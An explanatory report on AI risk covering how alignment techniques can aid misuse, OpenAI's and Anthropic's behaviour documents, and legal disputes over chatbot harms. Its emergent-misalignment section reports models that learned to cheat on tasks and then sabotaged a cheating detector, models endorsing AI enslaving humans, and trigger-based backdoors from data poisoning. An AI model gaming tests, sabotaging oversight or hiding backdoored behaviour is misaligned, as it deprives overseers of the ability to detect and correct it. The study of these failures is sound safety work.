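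They begin their treatment of misuse with the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. They think he concludes this too quickly. People outside the group whose goals the AI pursues have no protection, because the AI gives no weight to what they want. But if that group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, the AI has no reason to help one member enslave the rest.

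So it isn't true by definition that alignment leads to misuse. However, the AI systems now on sale are far from being aligned with everyone, because nobody knows how to combine the goals of billions of people who disagree, and companies earn money by serving paying customers.

There may be other ways to reduce misalignment without making misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI is aligned only with the goals people have now, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up as their goals change. A dictator needs dynamic alignment, since his plans will change as new enemies appear. Static alignment is less useful to him, but it turns into misalignment when decent people change their minds. Developers could also give an AI goals with built-in limits, such as "have fun tonight" rather than "maximise pleasure", so that it would gain less from seizing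 power.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a long criminal plan. It could also be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still be likely to take over later, which is the worst combination because it poses risks of both misuse and takeover.

### What current techniques do to each risk

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at the methods researchers actually use, and conclude that several of them probably do make catastrophic misuse easier.

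Representation engineering works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, researchers train a separate program to recognise which patterns of activations go with honesty. They then add those patterns while the model is running, which tends to make its answers more honest. The method could reduce misalignment by making a model less deceptive or less inclined to seek power, but an operator could also use it in reverse to make a model more dishonest. It requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly helps developers, people who steal a model, and anyone who downloads an openly released one.

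A second group of techniques relies on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate model and trains on the comparisons themselves. In constitutional AI, a language model does much of the judging, using written principles. Companies use these techniques to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

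Feedback training reduces misalignment by bringing a model's behaviour closer to what people prefer, but its effect on misuse is mixed. Training for harmlessness teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, while training for helpfulness and honesty makes its answers more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if it never learned to refuse. A tiny amount of further training can also undo the refusals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) concedes that its method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

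Another aim of safety research is corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, so a mistake in its training doesn't have to be permanent. But anyone who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones. How well corrigibility protects people therefore depends on the rules about who may make the corrections.

Giving an AI more agency, so that it pursues goals by itself over long periods, makes misalignment more dangerous but could reduce misuse. An extremely capable agent that was determined to resist misuse would probably succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't expect that we can rely on this. Few customers want an assistant that resists them, and training might teach an agent to carry out plans well without teaching it to resist misuse equally well. Current agents are also particularly easy to trick, because attackers can reach them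 in more ways than they can reach a chatbot.

Robustness research tries to make a model behave the same way in unfamiliar situations and when someone tries to trick it. If it succeeded, it could end jailbreaks. It doesn't give anyone a new way to change a model's goals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it a good candidate for easing the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. But its value depends on how the model already behaves, since robustness is good in a model that refuses to help terrorists but not in one that obeys a dictator. It would also make a model with bad goals harder to fix.

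They also see promise in AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned, for instance by monitoring it and restricting what it can access. This gives a malicious operator little help because it doesn't make the model more obedient.

### How much the conflict matters

The argument is most convincing for developers and others who can retrain a model, because they would use alignment techniques to make it serve them. It is weaker for ordinary customers of a company that keeps its model on its own computers. They can't retrain the model to stop refusing, so they have to trick it. In 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no solution to such tricks in sight. OpenAI's tests of its Astra model suggest that refusals have become much more reliable since then, though some attempts still get through.

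It is also unclear how much alignment research adds to the danger. Customers pay for AI that follows instructions, so companies would want it even if nobody feared a takeover. A malicious developer would therefore probably have most of these tools anyway.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and don't suggest giving up on alignment. Whether a technique is worth using depends on how much it changes each risk. If a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of equally bad misuse from 2% to 4%, the total risk falls by 3 percentage points, so the technique is worth using. If the chance of takeover starts at only 2% and the technique halves it, the same increase in misuse makes the total risk rise by 1 point. People who think misalignment is unlikely therefore have more reason to worry that alignment research will help misusers.

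A proposed research programme, "worst-case AI safety", would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone finer control over what AI does. Its proponents would also like technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the technique, a request that would seem normal to most biologists.

### Obedience or values of its own

A developer could also try to escape the conflict by training a model to have good values, so that it refuses to help bad people. In the hosting example, an agent that cares about the people it might hurt could refuse to attack the other firm even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it, whereas an agent trained mainly to follow instructions would go ahead.

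An obedient AI keeps people in charge, so they can fix their mistakes. But it also serves whoever controls it, even if that is a thief who stole the model, an executive who wants to seize power, or a government that takes over the company.

An AI with values of its own can refuse all of these people, as soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. But its values might be wrong. If it holds them firmly, it has a reason to resist correction, and its developers could have trouble telling a principled refusal from a malfunction. Every copy of a model also has the same values, so all the copies could make the same mistake together, whereas soldiers differ enough that a whole army rarely adopts a mistaken belief at once.

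A model with good values can still be deceived. The hackers who used Claude for spying posed as security testers, and a model that wanted to protect their targets could have helped because it believed it was making them safer. A model that refuses harmful requests because of its values still needs some way to check who is asking, or at least some suspicion.

In practice, developers combine the two approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how they want their models to behave, and they balance the two approaches differently.

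### OpenAI's answer

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Faithfulness to human intent is "the foundation of this approach", according to a company statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This doesn't mean taking orders literally, since OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

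OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and no message in a conversation can override them. Next come rules that OpenAI adjusts to the product or the user's age, then rules that developers can change, and then rules that users can change. The model should refuse to help someone build a bomb because a root rule forbids it, but it should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user on ethics.

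OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral decisions for a huge number of people.

The October version also adds a root rule on human oversight, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes. The model must remain corrigible and cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. It may not hide relevant information from them or evade monitoring. It should accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it feels certain, and raise any objections through proper channels.

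One of the Spec's examples shows how OpenAI wants a model to handle a user's conflicting wishes. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order straight away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should instead ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

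The Spec also sorts risks into three categories. According to Mowshowitz, these were misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions in the earlier version. They are now manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals separate from execution errors. That seems right, since a model that makes a mistake will usually accept correction, but one with the wrong goals might not.

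### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares its ideal for Claude to a person who has good personal values and is extremely good at their job.

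Anthropic considered training Claude to care only about conforming to an outside authority, such as the company or the constitution. Such a model might refuse to build a biological weapon because the constitution forbids it, rather than because people would die. The company worried that if the model ever stopped accepting that authority, it would have no other ethics to guide it.

For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety ahead of its broader ethics, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object to an order and decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to get its way. Each priority is meant to serve as a backup for the other. If training gives Claude bad values, people can still correct it, and if training fails to make Claude accept correction, it may at least behave decently.

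Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a description of good character. He regrets that OpenAI cut back a section headed "Love humanity" while retiring guidance on style, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

### An order from the top

Anthropic and OpenAI are closer than this contrast suggests. Both want a model that accepts shutdown and refuses to help with mass murder. They differ more over requests that no rule covers, where Anthropic gives Claude more room to act on its own ethics and OpenAI wants its model to stay closer to what the person asking intends.

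Neither approach fully deals with developer misuse, such as the fictional Dr Reeves's order to build secretly loyal systems. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. OpenAI's public commitments about its own conduct include a promise in its *Model Spec* (2025) that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate the most severe harms. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version keeps these "red-line" principles unchanged. Either company's model might well refuse an executive who simply typed the order.

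A more patient executive could retrain the model first. Both companies want their models to accept retraining by the people properly in charge, and a model may be unable to tell whether an executive is acting with the company's approval. A model that resisted retraining whenever it detected signs of a plot would also resist some legitimate retraining. Human checks are probably the better protection. A company can require several people to approve changes in training and let outsiders inspect the results.

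There is little evidence yet about which approach works better. OpenAI says its models don't fully reflect the Spec. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests, but the companies differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about their documents.

### When bad data makes a bad model

Measures against misuse can affect misalignment too. If a company keeps its model private, criminals can't download it and strip out the refusals, but independent researchers also find it harder to study the model for signs of misalignment. But a company that protects its training data from saboteurs may also prevent some misalignment, because a small amount of bad data can change a model's behavior much more than anyone intended.

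In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice.

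The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original model almost never did. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The second figure is a better guide to how common the problem was, but it is still very high for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

In the comparison groups, models trained on secure code stayed normal. Models trained on the same flawed code also almost always stayed normal if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to play a character who would secretly harm a user and who has bad opinions about other things as well.

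Betley and colleagues also compared these models with a model trained to comply with harmful requests. That model was much more likely to help with a crime, but less likely to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. This is good evidence that susceptibility to misuse and misalignment are different properties, and that training can increase one much more than the other.

Others have since found the effect in different models and with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A criminal who trains a model on harmful material might therefore end up with a model that is also dishonest with him.

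*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage from harmful training as broad but uneven across questions. It also reports that a model's activations before that training could help predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. If this holds up, developers might be able to find some of a model's weak points in advance.

The same thing can happen by accident in the kind of training companies do. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do worse things. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating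 was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the misbehavior beyond cheating, much as saying the code was for a security class did in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

This makes it look more serious that OpenAI rewarded break-ins during training before the Hugging Face attack. It suggests that when a company carelessly rewards one kind of bad behaviour, its models may develop others too, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's rewards caused the attack.

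A saboteur could deliberately make a model misaligned by poisoning its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a simple backdoor took a small number of poisoned documents, and that this number stayed about the same as models grew, at least for the sizes they tested. A large model can therefore be vulnerable even when the poisoned documents are a tiny share of its training data. Their backdoor mainly made models produce nonsense, which is probably easier to teach than a hidden aim. But Betley and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to act misaligned only when a trigger is present, so ordinary tests, which lack the trigger, would miss the misalignment.

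Repairs are possible once someone notices the problem. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely restore a model. Representation engineering also partly repaired the model in the Llama experiment. Adding the pattern for honesty cut the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and raised the honesty score above its original level. A malicious developer could also use this technique.

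## Whether the framing of a harm lets companies avoid responsibility

After an AI system harms someone, the company that made it can say that a customer misused the system, that the system acted on its own, that the harm was an accident, or that competition pushes every developer to take the same risks. Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "misaligned" and "rogue" because they expect these words to help companies defend themselves. Whether a description helps depends a lot on the audience, because a judge has to apply rules about duty, causation and foreseeability whatever the company calls the event, while newspaper readers and senators don't have to apply those rules.

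### "The user misused it"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to TechSpot, they accuse the company of selling a defective product, putting profits ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents about known dangers. They say ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and discouraged him from talking to his family.

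In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It added that, if anything could count as a cause, his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). "Misuse" is broader here than deliberately using AI to cause harm. In product liability law, it covers uses the maker didn't intend, such as standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb.

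Some of this wording is routine. A defendant in California generally has to raise its defences in its answer or risk losing them, so lawyers tend to list every one they might need. But OpenAI also gave specific grounds. It argued that Raine was too young to use ChatGPT under its terms of service, which also prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

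The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing" and replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He says OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to market without full testing, and twice changed its Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. OpenAI complains in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's lawsuit quotes selective portions of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

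### When misuse defeats a claim

Misuse can defeat a product liability claim completely, but the standard is high. Under California's model jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable to the maker, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Riding a kitchen chair down a ski slope might qualify, but standing on it wouldn't, because chair makers know that people do that. Similarly, since the late 1960s, US courts have expected carmakers to design for crashes, even though crashing isn't a car's intended use.

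Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the maker pays. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died when his car hit a roadside barrier, the door opened and he fell out. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors pointed out that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing a seat belt. California's Supreme Court held that juries in such cases can reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault. If a jury put the loss at $10 million and the driver's share at 30%, the carmaker would owe $7 million.

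OpenAI will probably struggle to show that Raine's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable. Its terms prohibited people from using the chatbot for self-harm, which suggests it expected that some might. His parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. If this is true, OpenAI had a warning about this particular user, which is more than foreseeability requires. His case wasn't unusual either, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

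The terms of service may also give OpenAI little protection for other reasons. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and Raine's parents, who never accepted the terms, are suing partly for their own loss.

OpenAI's arguments about causation and duty may be stronger than its argument about misuse. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are liable only in limited circumstances. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that a church's pastors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI could argue that it likewise had no duty to prevent Raine's suicide. His parents could reply that they are suing over the design of a product, and that companies owe their customers duties that pastors don't owe the people they counsel.

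A misuse defence would be harder still to raise against someone who never went looking for dangerous advice. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that sues technology companies, represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. It alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. None of this is proven, but a teenager who asks a chatbot how to live well is using it much as its maker would expect.

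The Raine case is now part of a San Francisco proceeding, which a judge created around the start of February 2026 to coordinate lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and mental illness. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October, including the Habib family's, and expects them to join the proceeding. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

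### The Florida State University shooting

Raine was both the user and the victim, but the other main test of the misuse argument concerns victims who had never used the chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT had advised the accused, a student, on guns, ammunition, and the place and time that would allow the most victims.

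Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Orlando Weekly reports that her lawyers call the chatbot the gunman's "co-conspirator" and say OpenAI was negligent to build a product that didn't push back harder. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

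In September OpenAI asked the court to throw out a suit over the FSU shooting. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But Joshi said when she sued that "OpenAI knew this would happen." Before it sought dismissal, OpenAI had told reporters that ChatGPT only gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal.

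A criminal's decision to commit a crime often relieves other people of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an open counter can't put all the blame on the burglar who takes one. Florida's Supreme Court applied a strict version of this idea in a 1997 case about a man shot by a stranger in a shop's car park. It held that the businesses responsible for security there could not reduce the damages they owed by assigning part of the fault to the gunman.

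If the judge follows that decision and a jury finds OpenAI negligent, the company won't be able to reduce the damages it owes by blaming the gunman. The suits therefore depend mostly on what OpenAI could have known and whether it had a duty to act on it.

The accounts of the chats differ. According to PBS, the lawsuit says that the student asked about the busiest times at the student union, which has shops and places to eat. Many students might ask the same thing when planning a meal. The prosecutors describe advice on finding the most victims. If the student said anything like that to ChatGPT, OpenAI could hardly call his purpose hidden. If he asked only harmless-sounding questions on different days, OpenAI would have had to connect them to see the danger.

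Even a company that sees danger doesn't always have a duty to report it. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeal court declined to follow that decision in 1991. A chatbot company also differs from a therapist because software handles most of its conversations and employees may never read them. Joshi argues in a lawsuit that OpenAI should have built guardrails to alert someone. But a company that reported every alarming chat would send the police to many harmless users, such as crime novelists.

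Joshi has also had to answer a free speech argument, and in October she told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. An earlier case gives her some support. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that when a family sued Character.AI, a chatbot companion company, over a boy's suicide, the judge rejected the same argument and let most of the claims proceed. But that was one trial judge's decision at an early stage, and other judges don't have to follow it.

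### "The AI did it"

A company can also blame the machine, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that when a person and an automated system fail together, people often blame the person too much. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming whoever was nearest to the technology similarly protects the technology's reputation.

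One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny them, but points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then gave them control at the most confusing moment.

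The 2018 Uber crash fits her description well, since prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company that had switched off the emergency brake. Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose the hosting company requires an employee to approve everything its agent does, and the agent sends her 400 commands a day. She approves them all, including one that deletes another firm's files. Her approval makes her look responsible, although nobody could properly check 400 commands a day.

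Blaming the system has the opposite effect, because it protects all the people involved and leaves the victim with nobody to sue. The best-known attempt was by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount later. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a "remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

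California has since ruled out this defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill covers companies at every stage from development to use, so neither the developer nor the hosting company in the example could use this defence.

AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make anyone liable. The firm that lost its files would still have to prove negligence or some other claim. The bill also expressly leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue, often on the same facts, that it had no way of knowing what the agent would do. The bill would probably allow wording like OpenAI's description of the Hugging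 Face break-in as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

A company also takes a legal risk when it calls its own model misaligned. It is saying publicly that its product didn't behave as intended, and someone suing over a defective product has to prove something quite similar. The word may therefore be less useful to a company's lawyers than Nguyen and colleagues fear. Their concern makes more sense for public discussion, because the word does draw attention away from decisions such as running a test without monitors.

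Some members of Congress want to go further than California. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

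A rule like that would make the law treat AI more like an employee. If a delivery driver runs someone over on his round, his employer generally has to pay, even if it chose and trained him carefully. No such general rule applies to machines, so someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to show that a person was careless or that the product was defective. The SAFE AI Act, which had not become law as of early December 2026, could remove that requirement if it passes, depending on its final wording.

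### "It was an accident"

Krueger thinks the word "accident" helps developers escape blame, because it makes a risk that they didn't take seriously sound like bad luck. He expects developers to deploy a technology carelessly by default when it can harm outsiders and no regulation stops them. He argues that developers who cause such harm should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. He doesn't want to call these cases misuse either, because that suggests someone set out to cause a disaster. He thinks that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in exchange for a large personal benefit.

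Steven Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents. He imagined someone who drives with his eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally crashes through the front door of an IKEA. The word "accidentally" sounds natural there, but nobody would think the driver innocent. Byrnes also mentioned the official inquiry into Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its name and still assigned a lot of blame.

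Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, sided with Krueger, saying that people who work in road safety are moving away from the word because it sounds like a child who has broken a vase and doesn't want to be told off. Byrnes thought the child was only saying he hadn't done it on purpose, and that his parents would probably answer that he should have been more careful. But Byrnes accepted that the child was also asking for much less blame than if he had meant to do it. They disagreed more about how much blame the word removes than about what it means.

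Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind safety plan, thought that "accident" could even sound like an accusation when a company has put a product on the market. People describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and blame Boeing for them. The company agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a related criminal charge. Shah agreed with Krueger that the word suggests less blame in other situations. Rob Bensinger objected instead that "accident" sounds too minor for the end of the world.

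Bensinger also warned against replacing it with "recklessness". A researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work may hear about "recklessness risk" and conclude that the warning is for somebody else. This seems right, and it applies to "negligence" too, since the engineers and the safety driver at Uber may each have felt careful.

Byrnes is mostly right about what happens in court. Negligence law is largely about accidents, and a defendant gains little by calling a harm one. Defendants in California used to ask judges to tell juries that some accidents are unavoidable and nobody's fault. The state's Supreme Court ended this in *Butigan v. Yellow Cab* (1958). It reasoned that a defendant who calls an accident unavoidable is only denying that he was negligent or that his negligence caused the harm, and that a separate instruction might confuse the jury.

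The framing matters more in insurance. Standard business liability policies in the US cover harm from an "accident", and California doesn't allow insurers to pay for harm that a policyholder caused wilfully. A developer with such a policy would therefore want a court to find that its employees were careless at worst. The victims might want the same finding if the developer couldn't pay them without its insurer.

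Krueger's objection is more convincing when the developer knew about the harm in advance. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in reply to Byrnes. By that test, xAI could have described only Grok's earliest sexualised images as accidents, if any.

### "Everyone is under the same pressure"

Krueger believes that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Shah replied that "structural" suggests to him that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If the word does suggest that, using it would excuse developers more thoroughly than using the word Krueger wants to replace.

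Krueger called this "a good point" and accepted that there might be a rhetorical case against the word. But he thought that if people talk only about blame, they may assume that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

An example with invented numbers shows what he means. Two developers are about to release competing agents, and each can run a full set of safety tests or skip them and release early. The table gives one developer's profit in millions of dollars.

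| | The rival tests | The rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer tests** | 100 | 60 |
| **The developer skips the tests** | 130 | 90 |

A developer earns $30 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore have a reason to skip them, and each ends up with $90 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had tested. A speech about responsibility doesn't change these payoffs. A manager who heeded it and tested alone would cost the company $30 million and might be replaced by someone less scrupulous.

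Now suppose that a developer who skips the tests would pay $50 million in damages on average. Skipping then earns $80 million if the rival tests and $40 million if it doesn't, so testing is $20 million better in both cases. The lawsuits change the incentives that Krueger is worried about, so blaming a particular company can also fix the structure if that company has to pay damages.

Liability works only if victims can find out what happened and the company can afford to pay. It fails for the disasters that concern Krueger most, those that cause human extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit. Governments would need to address those with rules that apply before the harm, such as compulsory testing or limits on what companies may build.

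Companies sometimes defend themselves by pointing to the whole industry's situation, as OpenAI did in its reply to California's suit. This is usually a weak legal defence, as the tug owners found in 1932. A developer also can't escape liability by showing that a rival would have released a similar agent a month later. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, many courts will hold both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

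The argument is stronger when a harm has too many contributors for anyone to trace it to any of them. The Alaskan village of Kivalina, which was losing its land to erosion as the sea ice melted, sued ExxonMobil and about two dozen other energy companies in 2008. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the village couldn't trace its losses to those particular companies' emissions. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012 for a different reason, which was that Congress had already given the problem to a federal agency.

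Some harms from AI could be hard to trace to any one company. If thousands of companies' systems gradually made it impossible to tell true news from false, a voter would struggle to sue any one of those companies. Most disputes so far are much simpler because the company involved is known. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its servers, and the Raine family knows which chatbot their son used.

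### Legal force and public argument

Misuse has the clearest legal effect of the four descriptions. It can defeat a product liability claim if the maker couldn't have foreseen it, and in California even foreseeable misuse can reduce an award. A structural explanation can also defeat a claim, but only when the harm is too diffuse to trace. "The AI did it" is not a defence in California, and a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada. "Accident" has little effect outside insurance. A company that uses either of the last two descriptions in court will usually still need to show that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, which it could argue without them.

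Unlike jurors, members of the public have no instructions to follow, and wording can change whom they blame. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues gave 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a car that hit a pedestrian. People who read a driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less than those who read a pedestrian-focused one. A version that put the crash in the context of other crashes made readers more likely to blame other factors and more supportive of safer streets.

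This result supports both Krueger and Shah. People who read about the wider pattern became more interested in structural remedies, as Krueger hopes, but they also spread the blame more widely, as Shah would expect. The experiment was about roads and measured opinions straight after reading, so it is only suggestive about AI.

Public argument can also lead to new laws. California's legislators passed AB 316 before any large AI company had tried the autonomy defence in a major case. The senators who want new liability rules are responding partly to talk of rogue agents, which they, at least, have taken as a reason to hold companies responsible.

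A company also has to consider how the public will react to its legal arguments. Tangermann quotes a lawyer, Emory Parker, who thought OpenAI's answer to the Raine family was a claim a company may be entitled to make but shouldn't, because of that reaction. Parker compared it to Disney's response when a man sued over his wife's death after a meal at one of its resorts. Disney argued that he had given up his right to go to court by signing up for a trial subscription to its streaming service years earlier. It dropped the argument in August 2024, after a public outcry and before a judge ruled on it.

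## Whether concern about future misalignment distracts from present harm

Critics of AI companies also complain that talk of misalignment draws attention to disasters that may never happen and away from people whom AI is already hurting. If they are right, misuse, negligence and misalignment compete for attention as well as for staff and money, because merely talking about one danger would set back work on the others.

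### The statement and the editorial

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

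In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the letter calling for an AI pause. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They complained that the letter left out the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

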